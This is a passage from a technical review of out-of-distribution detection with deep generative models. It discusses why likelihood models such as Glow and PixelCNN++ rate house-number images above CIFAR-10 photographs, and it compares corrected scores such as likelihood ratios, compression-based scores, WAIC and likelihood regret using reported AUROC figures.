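The benefit carried over to new outliers, and the inversion on SVHN disappeared. The detector is still impractical for house numbers because catching 95% of them means rejecting 87% of ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues don't state how much likelihood the CIFAR-10 images lost in the process.

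They also applied the method to language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, with Wikipedia articles as the training outliers. When the test outliers were emails, reviews and other web text, the average AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.992 for a model that predicts words and from 0.775 to 0.863 for one that predicts characters. Neither model had shown an inversion on average before this training.

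The Real NVPs that Kirichenko and colleagues trained against a single outlier set did not learn to reject others. The flow that had learned to reject SVHN, for instance, still gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. In their objective, an outlier stops counting once its log-likelihood falls below a cut-off, since otherwise the objective could grow forever by making outliers ever less likely. For colour images, the cut-off was −100,000. (A photograph at 3.46 bits per dimension has a log-likelihood of about −7,400 nats.)

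The variety of the training outliers probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Hendrycks and colleagues. In their classifier experiments, adding Gaussian noise to the training images did not produce useful outliers when the training data were complex. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved when the outliers came from 30 CIFAR-100 classes instead of 10, but adding more classes barely helped.

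Zhang and colleagues measured how much this kind of training worsens a model's fit to the data it is meant to learn. They trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST five times by maximum likelihood and five times with an added penalty on the likelihood of MNIST digits. The penalty raised the AUROC against MNIST from 0.097 to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell from −1,550 to −1,562, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. They tested only against MNIST, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could reject other outliers.

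It does show that PixelCNN++ can fit clothing almost as well as before while rejecting digits perfectly. So the architecture can represent a good solution, and the forward KL hardly penalises that solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from combining the architecture with maximum-likelihood training by gradient descent.

The loss of 12 nats is small but unexpected, because taking probability away from digits should, if anything, leave a little more for clothing. The network may have had to give up some of the local pixel predictions that work for both digits and clothes. In that case, maximum likelihood slightly favors the inverted solution with this architecture. But the extra penalty may also just have slowed the training on clothing, since both versions ran for the same number of steps.

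### Would another divergence help?

In the two-peak example, switching to the reverse KL raises the AUROC only from 0 to 0.5, even though the reverse KL heavily penalises probability placed where the data have none. The fitted Gaussian now covers only one peak, so it gives the outliers at 0 a lower likelihood than nearly all the data in that peak but a higher likelihood than nearly all the data in the other.

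With images, training on the reverse KL can also fail to penalize the probability a model gives to house numbers. Training estimates the reverse KL from the model's own samples, and a model that gives house numbers 10⁻³⁰⁷ of its probability will in practice never sample one. The estimate misses them even if the data distribution gives house numbers a probability of exactly zero, which makes the true reverse KL infinite. The same problem affects any objective that evaluates only training images and the model's samples, including the usual objectives for generative adversarial networks. Outlier Exposure avoids it by adding images that come from neither source.

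Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, compared several training methods on the same kind of network. An energy-based model is a network that maps each input to a single number, its energy E(x), and the density is

q(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. It is usually impossible to compute, but ranking inputs doesn't require it. The network can also have any structure, unlike a flow, which must be invertible.

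Two of their three methods approximate maximum likelihood. Contrastive divergence lowers the energy of training examples and raises the energy of the model's samples, while VERA uses a second network to estimate log Z. The third, sliced score matching, minimises a different divergence by fitting the gradient of the log-density at the training examples, so it doesn't need Z.

Elflein and colleagues report average precision, which summarises the purity of the accepted inputs across thresholds. Compared with flows, it was 11.9% higher on average with contrastive divergence, 4.3% higher with VERA and 4.3% lower with score matching. Moving away from maximum likelihood therefore did not consistently help.

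For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the average precision was 60.7% with contrastive divergence, 37.3% with VERA, 45.8% with score matching and 31.6% for Glow. If a test has equal numbers of ordinary inputs and outliers, guessing scores about 50% and the worst possible ranking scores about 31%. Contrastive divergence and VERA both approximate maximum likelihood, yet their scores differ more from each other than either does from score matching. The contrastive divergence score also had a standard deviation of 24.6 points between runs. Differences this large make it hard to see any effect of the divergence that training minimizes.

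Changing the network had a more consistent effect. Adding narrow bottlenecks raised the average precision against natural images for all three training methods, by 15% to 20% for the models trained on CIFAR-10.

A more favourable result for a new objective comes from Daniel and Tamar (2020), in *Soft-IntroVAE*, who trained a VAE adversarially. The encoder learns to produce a high likelihood bound for real images and a low one for images that the decoder generates. The decoder learns to generate images that get a high bound anyway. In an idealised analysis, this process has an equilibrium in which the model minimises

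KL(p || q) + γ H(q)

where γ is a weight. This is the forward KL plus a penalty on the model's entropy, so it discourages spreading out. Daniel and Tamar report near-perfect detection on all the tasks from the original study by Nalisnick and colleagues, and far better results than with a standard VAE.

The entropy penalty may not be the reason, because it rewards a model for concentrating its probability anywhere, including on simple outliers. In the example with a million items, moving a tenth of the probability onto the 10,000 outliers adds 0.105 nats to the forward KL but lowers the model's entropy by 0.135 nats. With γ = 1, the value used in all of Daniel and Tamar's experiments, the objective therefore improves. (Their analysis guarantees the equilibrium only when γ is small enough.)

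The adversarial training seems a more likely reason. Early in training, the decoder's images look little like photographs, so teaching the encoder to give them a low bound resembles Outlier Exposure, with the decoder supplying the outliers. The bound may also fall further below the true likelihood for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, which would improve detection without making the density more accurate.

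### The case against the objective

Maximum likelihood often produces models that detect outliers well. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports a VAE trained on SVHN whose likelihood has an AUROC of 0.982 against CIFAR-10 and 1 against both MNIST and random noise. The same model has an AUROC of 0.213 against images of a constant colour, which means it usually assigns them higher likelihood than SVHN images. The objective and the trained network are the same in every comparison, so the difference comes from the outliers.

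The architecture matters too. Just and Ghosal trained a full-covariance Gaussian and masked autoregressive flows on CIFAR-10 by maximum likelihood, and each model perfectly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Mode covering alone therefore can't explain why Glow fails on the same pair. Something about Glow would also have to make it assign the misplaced probability to house numbers.

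Likelihood inversion can also occur when the model misplaces no probability, as in the Gaussian example, where the model is perfect and the outliers have 80% of the data's variance. Mode covering therefore can't be the whole cause.

Zhang and colleagues would answer that this example doesn't resemble the image data, because they assume that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap. Even if that assumption holds, estimation error is only part of an explanation. A flow with Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density, whatever objective it was trained with, so it can never match a distribution that gives some images zero density. A Glow trained on SVHN therefore also gives CIFAR-10 photographs too much density, yet it correctly assigns them lower likelihoods than house numbers. Estimation error alone doesn't explain why the error is so much larger for house numbers,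 and the best evidence on that concerns smoothness and local pixel prediction. The error persists under maximum likelihood because correcting it would barely raise the likelihood of the training images.

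## Would a perfect density model detect every outlier?

Even if the model equals the data distribution p exactly, how well p(x) works as an outlier score depends on where the outliers fall. Under one assumption about where they fall, no other score detects them better.

### When density is the best score

Let the outliers come from a distribution u and make up a share α of all inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is an outlier is

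αu(x) / (αu(x) + (1 − α)p(x))

For a given α, this depends only on the ratio u(x)/p(x) and rises with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the largest possible share of outliers at every false-alarm rate. Flagging a region adds false alarms in proportion to p and catches outliers in proportion to u, so a detector should flag the regions with the highest u/p first.

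If the outliers are uniform, u(x) is a constant c and the ratio is c/p(x). The inputs with the lowest density then have the highest ratios, and Bishop's threshold rejects these inputs. Bishop showed that the threshold gives the best decision in this case. Järve and colleagues add that it also gives the highest possible AUROC.

If image outliers were uniformly distributed, every possible array of pixel values would be equally common, and practically all of them would look like static. Trained models already give static a very low likelihood, but the guarantee doesn't extend to images of house numbers.

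Järve and colleagues derive a weaker condition than uniform outliers under which density is still the best score. All inputs with the same p(x) must have the same outlier density u(x), and the ratio u/p must fall as p rises. For example, suppose p is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the outliers follow a Gaussian with the same centre. If the outliers have twice the variance, both conditions hold. If they have 80% of the variance, u/p is highest at the centre, so the best detector flags the inputs with the *highest* density. Bishop's rule then produces the worst possible ranking, which is why the perfect model in the earlier example had an AUROC of practically zero.

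### Edge, area or volume

A density also depends on the coordinates used to record the inputs, and Le Lan and Dinh base their argument against density thresholds on this. An invertible change of coordinates f loses no information, but it stretches some regions and squeezes others. As in a normalizing flow, this divides the density at x by |det J(x)|, the factor by which f expands volume near x.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 1 metre, and an edge of x metres has density 2x. An inspector could record the edge x, the area of a face x², or the volume x³, and each of these determines the other two. Dividing the edge's density by the derivative of x² or x³ gives a density of 2x/(2x) = 1 for the area and 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x) for the volume. The last column applies Bishop's rule with a threshold that accepts 95% of the cubes.

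| Recorded value | Density, 10 cm edge | Density, 90 cm edge | Cubes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.2 | 1.8 | Edges below 22 cm |
| Face area | 1 | 1 | None stand out |
| Volume | 6.67 | 0.74 | Edges above 97 cm |

Every row describes the same cubes, and the probability of making each kind doesn't change. If we record volume rather than edge, the smallest cubes go from least normal to most normal. If we record area, every cube has the same log-density, so density can't rank them. A typicality test fails too, because every log-density equals the average.

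Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same result for an object however it is recorded. We already expect this of a perfect classifier, which should still recognise a cat after someone converts the file to another format. The results above violate this principle.

They prove that a change of coordinates can alter the ranking in almost any way. If p is positive throughout a convex region, then for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density at every x is exactly s(x). The construction changes only one coordinate, replacing its value with the integral of p/s along it. The Jacobian determinant of this change is p/s, and dividing p by it gives s.

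Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates doesn't help either. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged. They map the data to a uniform distribution, rotate the inside of a ball so that the two points swap places, and undo the first map. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays uniform. Two perfect normalizing flows can therefore map the same data distribution to the same Gaussian, yet one puts a particular image near the centre and the other puts it far out. This means the latent term alone can't identify outliers reliably, even in a perfect flow.

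Although nobody chooses pixel coordinates to defeat a detector, Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixel values already reflect many arbitrary choices, such as how manufacturers tune sensors and how researchers shrink images. They also construct a set of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with colour values spread evenly from 0 to 10. About one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels share a tiny range of values, so their density matches that of the black ones, about 0.001. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold flags them and accepts the white ones. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.) A person would pick out the white pixels, but the grey ones are ten times rarer, so it isn't obvious that the detector is wrong.

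The coordinate argument doesn't explain the likelihood inversion, because the inversion also occurs in PixelCNN, which models discrete images, and relabelling discrete images doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete data, but note that choosing which inputs to treat as identical can have a similar effect.

The ratio u(x)/p(x), by contrast, is the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant. Thresholding p alone amounts to assuming that outliers are uniform in the chosen coordinates. Ranking the cubes by their density in edge length is optimal if outliers are uniform in edge length, and the same holds for area and volume.

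Järve and colleagues suspect that one can always transform the space so that the outliers become uniform. They are right under mild conditions, since some map makes the outlier density u uniform, and the same map turns the density p of the ordinary data into p/u. But anyone who can build that map already knows u and could use the ratio p/u directly.

### Inputs outside the support

Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates can't raise a density of zero. The factory never makes a cube with a 2-metre edge, so such a cube has zero density whether the inspector records edge, area or volume. If CIFAR-10's distribution never produces a house number, then in any coordinates a perfect model gives every house number a lower density than any CIFAR-10 photograph.

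This reply holds for the true distribution but not for trained flows, because their support includes every image. If a model of the cubes gives a 2-metre edge a density of 0.000001, a scale that compresses the lengths around 2 metres by a factor of ten million raises that density to 10, which is higher than the density of any cube the factory makes.

Le Lan and Dinh also doubt that the true supports are disjoint, since even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data would make both densities positive everywhere. That is correct, but the density of the training distribution could still be extremely small at images of house numbers. In ordinary pixel coordinates, a perfect model might still assign those images the lowest densities.

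### No score beats every alternative

Zhang and colleagues prove a further limit, which applies even to tests that use p itself. For any score computed from a single input, there are outlier distributions on which the score performs no better than chance. This requires only that different inputs can share a score, as they must when one number summarises thousands of pixel values. Moving probability among inputs with equal scores changes the distribution of the inputs but not the distribution of the scores, so the score can't distinguish the new input distribution from the original.

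Their example uses a standard Gaussian in two dimensions as p, with log p(x) as the score. The density depends only on the distance from the centre. To make one set of outliers, they draw points from p and, whenever a point's two coordinates have opposite signs, flip the sign of the second, so all the outliers lie in two of the four quadrants. To make another set, they move each point drawn from p onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Both sets have exactly the same distribution of log-densities as the ordinary data, so the AUROC is 0.5. The typicality test also fails, because it uses only the log-density.

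Other scores would detect these outliers. Checking whether a point lies exactly on the diagonal catches the second set with practically no false alarms. Checking whether the signs match detects the first set with an AUROC of 0.75, and no score can do better because half of the ordinary points have matching signs too. The theorem therefore implies that every detector misses some outliers, but another detector may catch them. A claim that a score works needs to specify which outliers it detects.

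The theorem is also less of a concern for a filter that judges one input at a time. In the example, p could have produced each outlier, and the outliers are recognizable mostly because so many of them share a pattern. House numbers are different if CIFAR-10 could never contain one.

### Learning from normal data alone

Even if outliers always fall outside the support of p, a detector has to infer that support from a finite sample. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine when this is possible. An algorithm receives only ordinary examples and general assumptions about the distributions of ordinary data and outliers. It succeeds if, with high probability, its error rate comes as close as required to the best achievable. The table separates two levels of success. At the weaker level, the number of examples needed can depend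 on the unknown distributions, while the stronger level requires one sample size that works for every pair of distributions that fits the assumptions.

| Assumption | Weaker level | Stronger level |
|---|---|---|
| Supports are disjoint | No | No |
| Supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
| Supports are disjoint and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
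| Supports are disjoint and the ordinary one is convex | No | No |
| The same, and ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture that Fang and colleagues published in 2022. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every outlier is the same number in that range, one that never occurs among the ordinary inputs. No finite sample of ordinary inputs reveals which number it is. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for all such problems, where α is the fraction of inputs that are outliers. If one input in ten is an outlier, this bound is 9%, and simply accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%. So Zhang and colleagues' assumption of disjoint supports would let a *perfect* model detect house numbers, but it isn't enough for learning a detector from photographs.

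If the supports are a known distance apart, an algorithm can simply accept any input within that distance of a training example. This method never accepts an outlier, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all ordinary inputs. Bishop's rule also has some support when the ordinary density is smooth, meaning that there is a known limit on how quickly it can change. Because the density is zero at the outliers, smoothness means it must also be low near them. An algorithm can then estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough.

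These guarantees are of little use for images. The number of training examples needed to cover a region with balls around them can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in 3,072 dimensions. Distance and smoothness also depend on the coordinates, so the assumptions still involve a choice of coordinates, which Le Lan and Dinh want people to justify.

### Worse models that detect better

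Because the best score is a ratio, a model's errors can happen to improve detection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two Glow models, the worse-fitting one detected celebrity faces slightly better than the true model did. Its errors lowered the likelihood of both the faces and the in-distribution images, but lowered it more for the faces.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example. The ordinary data are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers have mean 2 and the same variance. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The best fit is μ = 0, but detection keeps improving as μ moves towards minus infinity. The table shows the results for three values of μ and adds a second set of outliers at −2.

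| Model mean μ | KL(data \|\| model), nats | AUROC, outliers at 2 | AUROC, outliers at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −5 | 12.5 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Moving the model to the left helps only because the outliers are on the right. Someone who doesn't know which side they will come from has no reason to prefer the wrong model.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in the features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes from ImageNet photographs. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, with a shared covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then gradually replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same variance. The fit to ordinary images steadily worsened, while detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, steadily improved.

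A likely reason is that the fitted covariance gives the wrong directions too much weight. A Gaussian penalises deviations most in the directions where the training data vary least, which may not be the directions that separate new classes from old ones. In another experiment that supports this, they kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given set of outliers, which raised the average AUROC of a closely related distance score by more than 10 percentage points. But for one network, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal species.

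Among Real NVPs of different sizes trained on CelebA, the models with the worst fit detected CIFAR-10 images poorly. Larger models did better at first, but then the AUROC fell as the likelihood kept improving.

Training time can have a similar effect. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect traffic signs from the GTSRB data set. The AUROC was 0.631 after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and 0.550 after the full 250, while the overlap between the two data sets' likelihood histograms grew from 0.836 to 0.864. Montazeran and Köthe attribute the decline in AUROC to a growing overlap between the two supports, but that can't be literally true, because Glow gives every image a positive density from the first epoch.

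Most of their results use a different score, based on how much an image would change the weights in each layer if training continued on it. On single images, stopping early raised the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.977, but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against ImageNet from 0.700 to 0.589. The stopping point they report ranges from the 1st epoch to the 150th, depending on the training data and on whether the test used one image or five, so it would be hard to know when to stop without examples of outliers.

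Some evidence points the other way. On features from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Järve and colleagues' diffusion model detected outliers better than three simpler density estimators, and they conclude that better density estimators detect outliers better. The ranking among the simpler estimators fits this conclusion less well, because a mixture of Gaussians did worse than a single Gaussian in three of the four comparisons, even though it is more flexible.

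### Improbable or unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues argue that p(x) answers a different question from the one a detector faces. It measures how concentrated the ordinary data are around x. The detector needs the probability that x came from somewhere else, and for that it also needs to know how common x is among outliers. A genuine input can be improbable just because it is rare. (Most of their paper makes a parallel complaint about classifiers. A network that is unsure whether a picture shows a cat or a dog has not thereby detected an aeroplane, and it may be quite confident about the aeroplane.)

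They imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model that captures these frequencies will rate almost any dog as more of an outlier than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

Differences in breed frequency alone wouldn't make a perfect model fail. If an aeroplane never appears in the data, its probability is zero, below that of the rarest dog. But when a model gives every image some density, details irrelevant to the user also affect the ranking. In pixel data, those details can affect it far more than breed frequency does. If one breed is 100 times as common as another, their log-likelihoods differ by less than 7 bits. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a log-likelihood about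 3,300 bits higher than it gives photographs.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend modelling a coarser description of each input, one that keeps the attributes that separate familiar things from unfamiliar ones and ideally nothing else. In the example of cats and dogs, the species would be enough. But the right description depends on what the user counts as unfamiliar, and users may disagree about whether a drawing of a cat is an outlier. Li and colleagues concede that the description can be hard to specify even when the user knows what should count as an outlier.

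## Which corrected scores work, and where do they fail?

If we knew the outlier distribution u, the best score would be the ratio of its density to the density of the ordinary data. We don't, so several corrected scores use a stand-in for u in the ratio. Others look for signs that an input is unlike the training data, such as disagreement between several copies of the model. The papers that introduced these scores often report an AUROC above 0.9 for house numbers, where raw likelihood scores below 0.1, but later reruns gave worse results.

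### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train two autoregressive models with the same architecture. The main model q learns from the ordinary data. The background model b learns from copies of the same data with random errors in some of the values, usually 10% to 20% of them. The score is

log q(x) − log b(x)

and a low value marks an outlier. The idea is that an input has a background part, such as the blank area around a shoe, and a semantic part, the shoe itself. Random errors spoil the shape of the shoe, but b can still learn how common blank areas are. If the two parts are independent and both models predict the background equally well, the subtraction removes the background's contribution.

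In a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood correlated at 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits are mostly black, which helps explain their high scores. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST images from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.095 to 0.930. Striped dresses were among the clothes with the lowest ratios, so the ratio still gives low scores to clothes that are merely rare.

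Ren and colleagues developed the method for medical classifiers that identify bacteria from DNA and will encounter many kinds that nobody has catalogued. They trained a recurrent network on sequences of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and used 60 classes discovered after 2016 as outliers. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. The ratio reduced this dependence and raised the AUROC to 0.755, while the best detector based on a classifier reached 0.697. Even so, when an outlier is paired with a sequence from the known classes, the ratio ranks the two wrongly about a quarter of the time.

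In theory, the ratio is the best score for outliers drawn from b, which are clothes with random errors. Digits look nothing like these, but the ratio still catches them because b predicts digits about as well as q does, which leaves a ratio near zero, while q predicts most clothes clearly better than b does. The method therefore depends on how well b happens to predict kinds of images that neither model was trained on.

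Schirrmeister and colleagues replace b with a general image model trained on a large collection such as 80 Million Tiny Images. Glow ranks images similarly whatever its training data, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes most of what they share. This method assumes that outliers look like typical images from the large collection. Zhang and colleagues point out that a likelihood ratio is optimal when the assumption about the outliers is right, but that any such choice makes it worse at detecting other outliers.

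The general collection also contains images like the ordinary ones, which limits how high the ratio can go. Suppose one image in a thousand in the collection comes from the ordinary distribution. A perfect general model then gives each ordinary image at least a thousandth of the density that a perfect specialised model gives it, so the log-ratio can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Zhang and colleagues saw about that much variation between training runs of PixelCNN++. Detection therefore relies on outliers scoring far below zero. If an input resembles nothing in either training set, the score is just the difference between the two models' errors.

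### Subtracting the compressed file size

A file compressor can take the place of the second model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compress each image without loss and divide the file size in bits by the number of colour values, which gives L(x). Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ q(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high value marks an outlier. This is also a likelihood ratio, because one can treat a compressor as a model that gives each image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its file size in bits. The implied guess is that simple images are far more common among outliers. An image whose file is one byte smaller counts as 256 times more common.

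To see the correction at work, take a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. It averaged 2.21 bits per dimension on test photographs and 1.19 on house numbers. Suppose that a photograph and a house number with exactly these scores compress to 1,600 and 1,000 bytes. (The file sizes are invented for illustration.)

| Bits per dimension | Photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.21 | 1.19 |
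| Compressed size | 4.17 | 2.60 |
| Compression score S | −1.96 | −1.41 |

Raw likelihood ranks the house number as more normal than the photograph. The model uses 1.96 fewer bits per dimension than the compressor on the photograph but only 1.41 fewer on the house number, so the corrected score ranks the house number as the outlier. This ranking is correct only if the house number's compressed file is at least 392 bytes smaller than the photograph's. If the house number compressed to 1,300 bytes, its corrected score would be −2.20, compared with −1.96 for the photograph, and it would again rank as more normal.

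Serrà and colleagues also suggest flagging any input with a score above zero, which means that the compressor needs fewer bits than the model to encode it. That rule would accept both images in the example. A threshold based on the scores of ordinary images can separate the two, but only if it falls between −1.96 and −1.41.

The argument for the correction is that file size and likelihood are strongly correlated. Across twelve data sets, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. These figures probably overstate the correlation on ordinary images, because the twelve sets include random noise and images of a single colour, which lie at opposite extremes of both measures. File size alone had an AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 of Glow's likelihood. But for traffic signs,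 file size scored 0.356 and the likelihood scored 0.609, so the likelihood reflects more than file size.

With the FLIF compressor, the corrected score reached 0.950 for Glow and 0.929 for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Against CIFAR-100, it reached 0.736 for Glow and 0.535 for PixelCNN++.

Serrà and colleagues used CIFAR-10's training photographs, not held-out ones, as the ordinary inputs. Glow's score ranked CIFAR-10's test photographs as more unusual than the training photographs 61.8% of the time, so the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 is best compared with 0.618 instead of 0.5. This bias is too small to explain the result for SVHN.

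The method needs no second network, and Serrà and colleagues describe it as parameter-free, but the user has to choose a compressor, and that choice can determine whether the method works. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three at 0.974, and PNG was the worst at 0.787.

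Serrà and colleagues also report that larger models detect outliers better. Their results against SVHN for three sizes of Glow, supposedly all with PNG, rise from 0.765 to 0.783 to 0.950. But 0.950 matches their FLIF result for the largest model, and they also give a PNG result of only 0.787 for that model. If the 0.950 is mislabelled, most of the apparent benefit of size comes from switching from PNG to FLIF.

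### Disagreement between models

The score that Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed in 2018, WAIC (the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion), uses several models trained from different starting points. It takes the average of their log-likelihoods for an input and subtracts the variance:

WAIC(x) = mean[log q(x)] − variance[log q(x)]

The guess is that independently trained models agree about ordinary inputs and disagree about outliers. In the original results, models trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 1.000 against SVHN and 0.997 against CelebA, but models trained on FashionMNIST reached only 0.766 against MNIST.

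When Ren and colleagues tried the score with five of their own models, it reached 0.221 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, which is better than the 0.089 of raw likelihood but far worse than chance. On bacterial DNA it scored 0.628, practically the same as raw likelihood. This isn't an exact replication, because their image models were PixelCNN++, whereas Choi, Jang and Alemi had used VAEs for the greyscale images. The results still show that disagreement between models is not a dependable sign of an outlier.

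The formula itself may be part of the problem. It subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one, so a change of units can change which inputs the detector flags. In Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, house numbers score about 2,290 nats higher than photographs. If the models agreed perfectly about photographs, a standard deviation of only 48 nats (0.02 bits per dimension) between their scores for a house number would cancel this advantage. With the same formula in bits per dimension, the models would have to disagree about 46 times as much to cancel it.

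### Scores for variational autoencoders

A VAE's training objective is a lower bound B on the log-likelihood, and the bound is tight only when the encoder proposes good hidden variables for the image. *Likelihood Regret*, by Xiao, Yan and Amit, measures how much B rises when the encoder is free to adapt to a single image:

regret(x) = max over e of B(x, e) − B(x, ê)

Here ê is the trained encoder, and e is an encoder optimised for x alone. The trained encoder presumably handles familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

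Since the decoder stays fixed, the model's true likelihood for the image doesn't change. Regret therefore measures how much of the gap between the bound and the likelihood comes from the encoder. An image of a house number could have a high likelihood under the model and still be easy to flag as an outlier if the encoder encodes it poorly.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one that proposed WAIC) retested regret. Regret raised the AUROC from 0.081 to 0.953 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.161 to 0.964 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, but lowered it from 0.595 to 0.513 on the LSUN scene photographs. Regret needs no extra data, but it works only for VAEs and has to run an optimisation for every image. In these tests it processed about 2.5 images per second.

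The ROSE score estimates how strongly a new input would change the trained model. For each layer, it computes gᵀF⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the input's log-likelihood with respect to the layer's weights and F is the average of ggᵀ over ordinary images. It then standardises each layer's value and keeps the largest. ROSE processed about 110 images per second. It scored 0.907 for the CIFAR-10 VAE against SVHN, but only 0.562 for a Glow trained on FashionMNIST against MNIST.

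A hierarchical VAE has several layers of hidden variables, from fine detail at the bottom to overall content at the top. If the bottom layers describe textures that most images share, they can give an unfamiliar image a high likelihood. One can test for this by taking the bottom k layers from the model's own predictions, given the layers above, without letting the encoder fit them to the image. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn and colleagues, 2021) scores an input by the resulting drop in the bound:

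B(x) − B₍>k₎(x)

where B₍>k₎ is the bound when the encoder supplies only the layers above k. A large drop means that the upper layers couldn't account for the image. The guess is that outliers share fine detail with the training data but differ in content. An outlier with familiar content and strange textures, such as a photograph with a faint artificial pattern over it, would violate that guess. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier method, which used only the second of these bounds, improved detection but gave worse approximate likelihoods. The method also requires a VAE with several layers, and someone has to choose k.

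### Rare combinations of statistics

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also uses the likelihood without assuming that a high value is good. It computes several statistics t₁, …, t_m for every training image, fits a second density k to them, and scores a new input by

log k(t₁(x), …, t_m(x))

The method treats an input as suspicious if its combination of statistics is rare among the training images. When log-likelihood is the only statistic, the method flags unusually high values as well as unusually low ones, much like the typicality test.

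The second density takes little compute to fit because it has only a few inputs. But the method can't detect outliers whose statistics are ordinary, and adding a statistic helps only if its values are unusual for those outliers. Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided test on Glow's log-likelihood alone. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.845, but as in Wang and colleagues' tests, the AUROC against CelebA fell, this time from 0.621 to 0.458. Kim and Yoon tested a related method that fits a mixture of Gaussians to several statistics. Its AUROC was 0.892 against SVHN, but the AUROC against CelebA again fell, from 0.635 to 0.405.

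### Darker and brighter house numbers

Choi and colleagues tested whether likelihood ratios still detect house numbers as outliers when the brightness of the images changes. They varied the brightness of SVHN images from a fifth of normal to almost twice normal and scored them with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. They tested four versions of the likelihood ratio, which differ in how they damage the images used to train the background model. One uses random errors, as Ren and colleagues do. The other three blur the images, either with a Gaussian filter or by discarding the weaker components of the singular value decomposition (SVD) or the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The table shows the AUROCs.

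| Score | Brightness 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 (normal) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, SVD blur | 0.296 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.749 |
| Ratio, DCT blur | 0.653 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.886 |
| Ratio, Gaussian blur | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.638 | 0.312 |
| Ratio, random errors | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.208 | 0.457 |
| ROSE | 0.809 | 0.861 | 0.907 | 0.934 | 0.965 |

The three blurred versions seem equally good on ordinary SVHN images, so testing on those alone would not have revealed that two of them fail when the brightness changes. With SVD blur, the AUROC falls from 0.913 to 0.296 on the darkest images, although they show the same digits. Gaussian blur fails on bright images instead.

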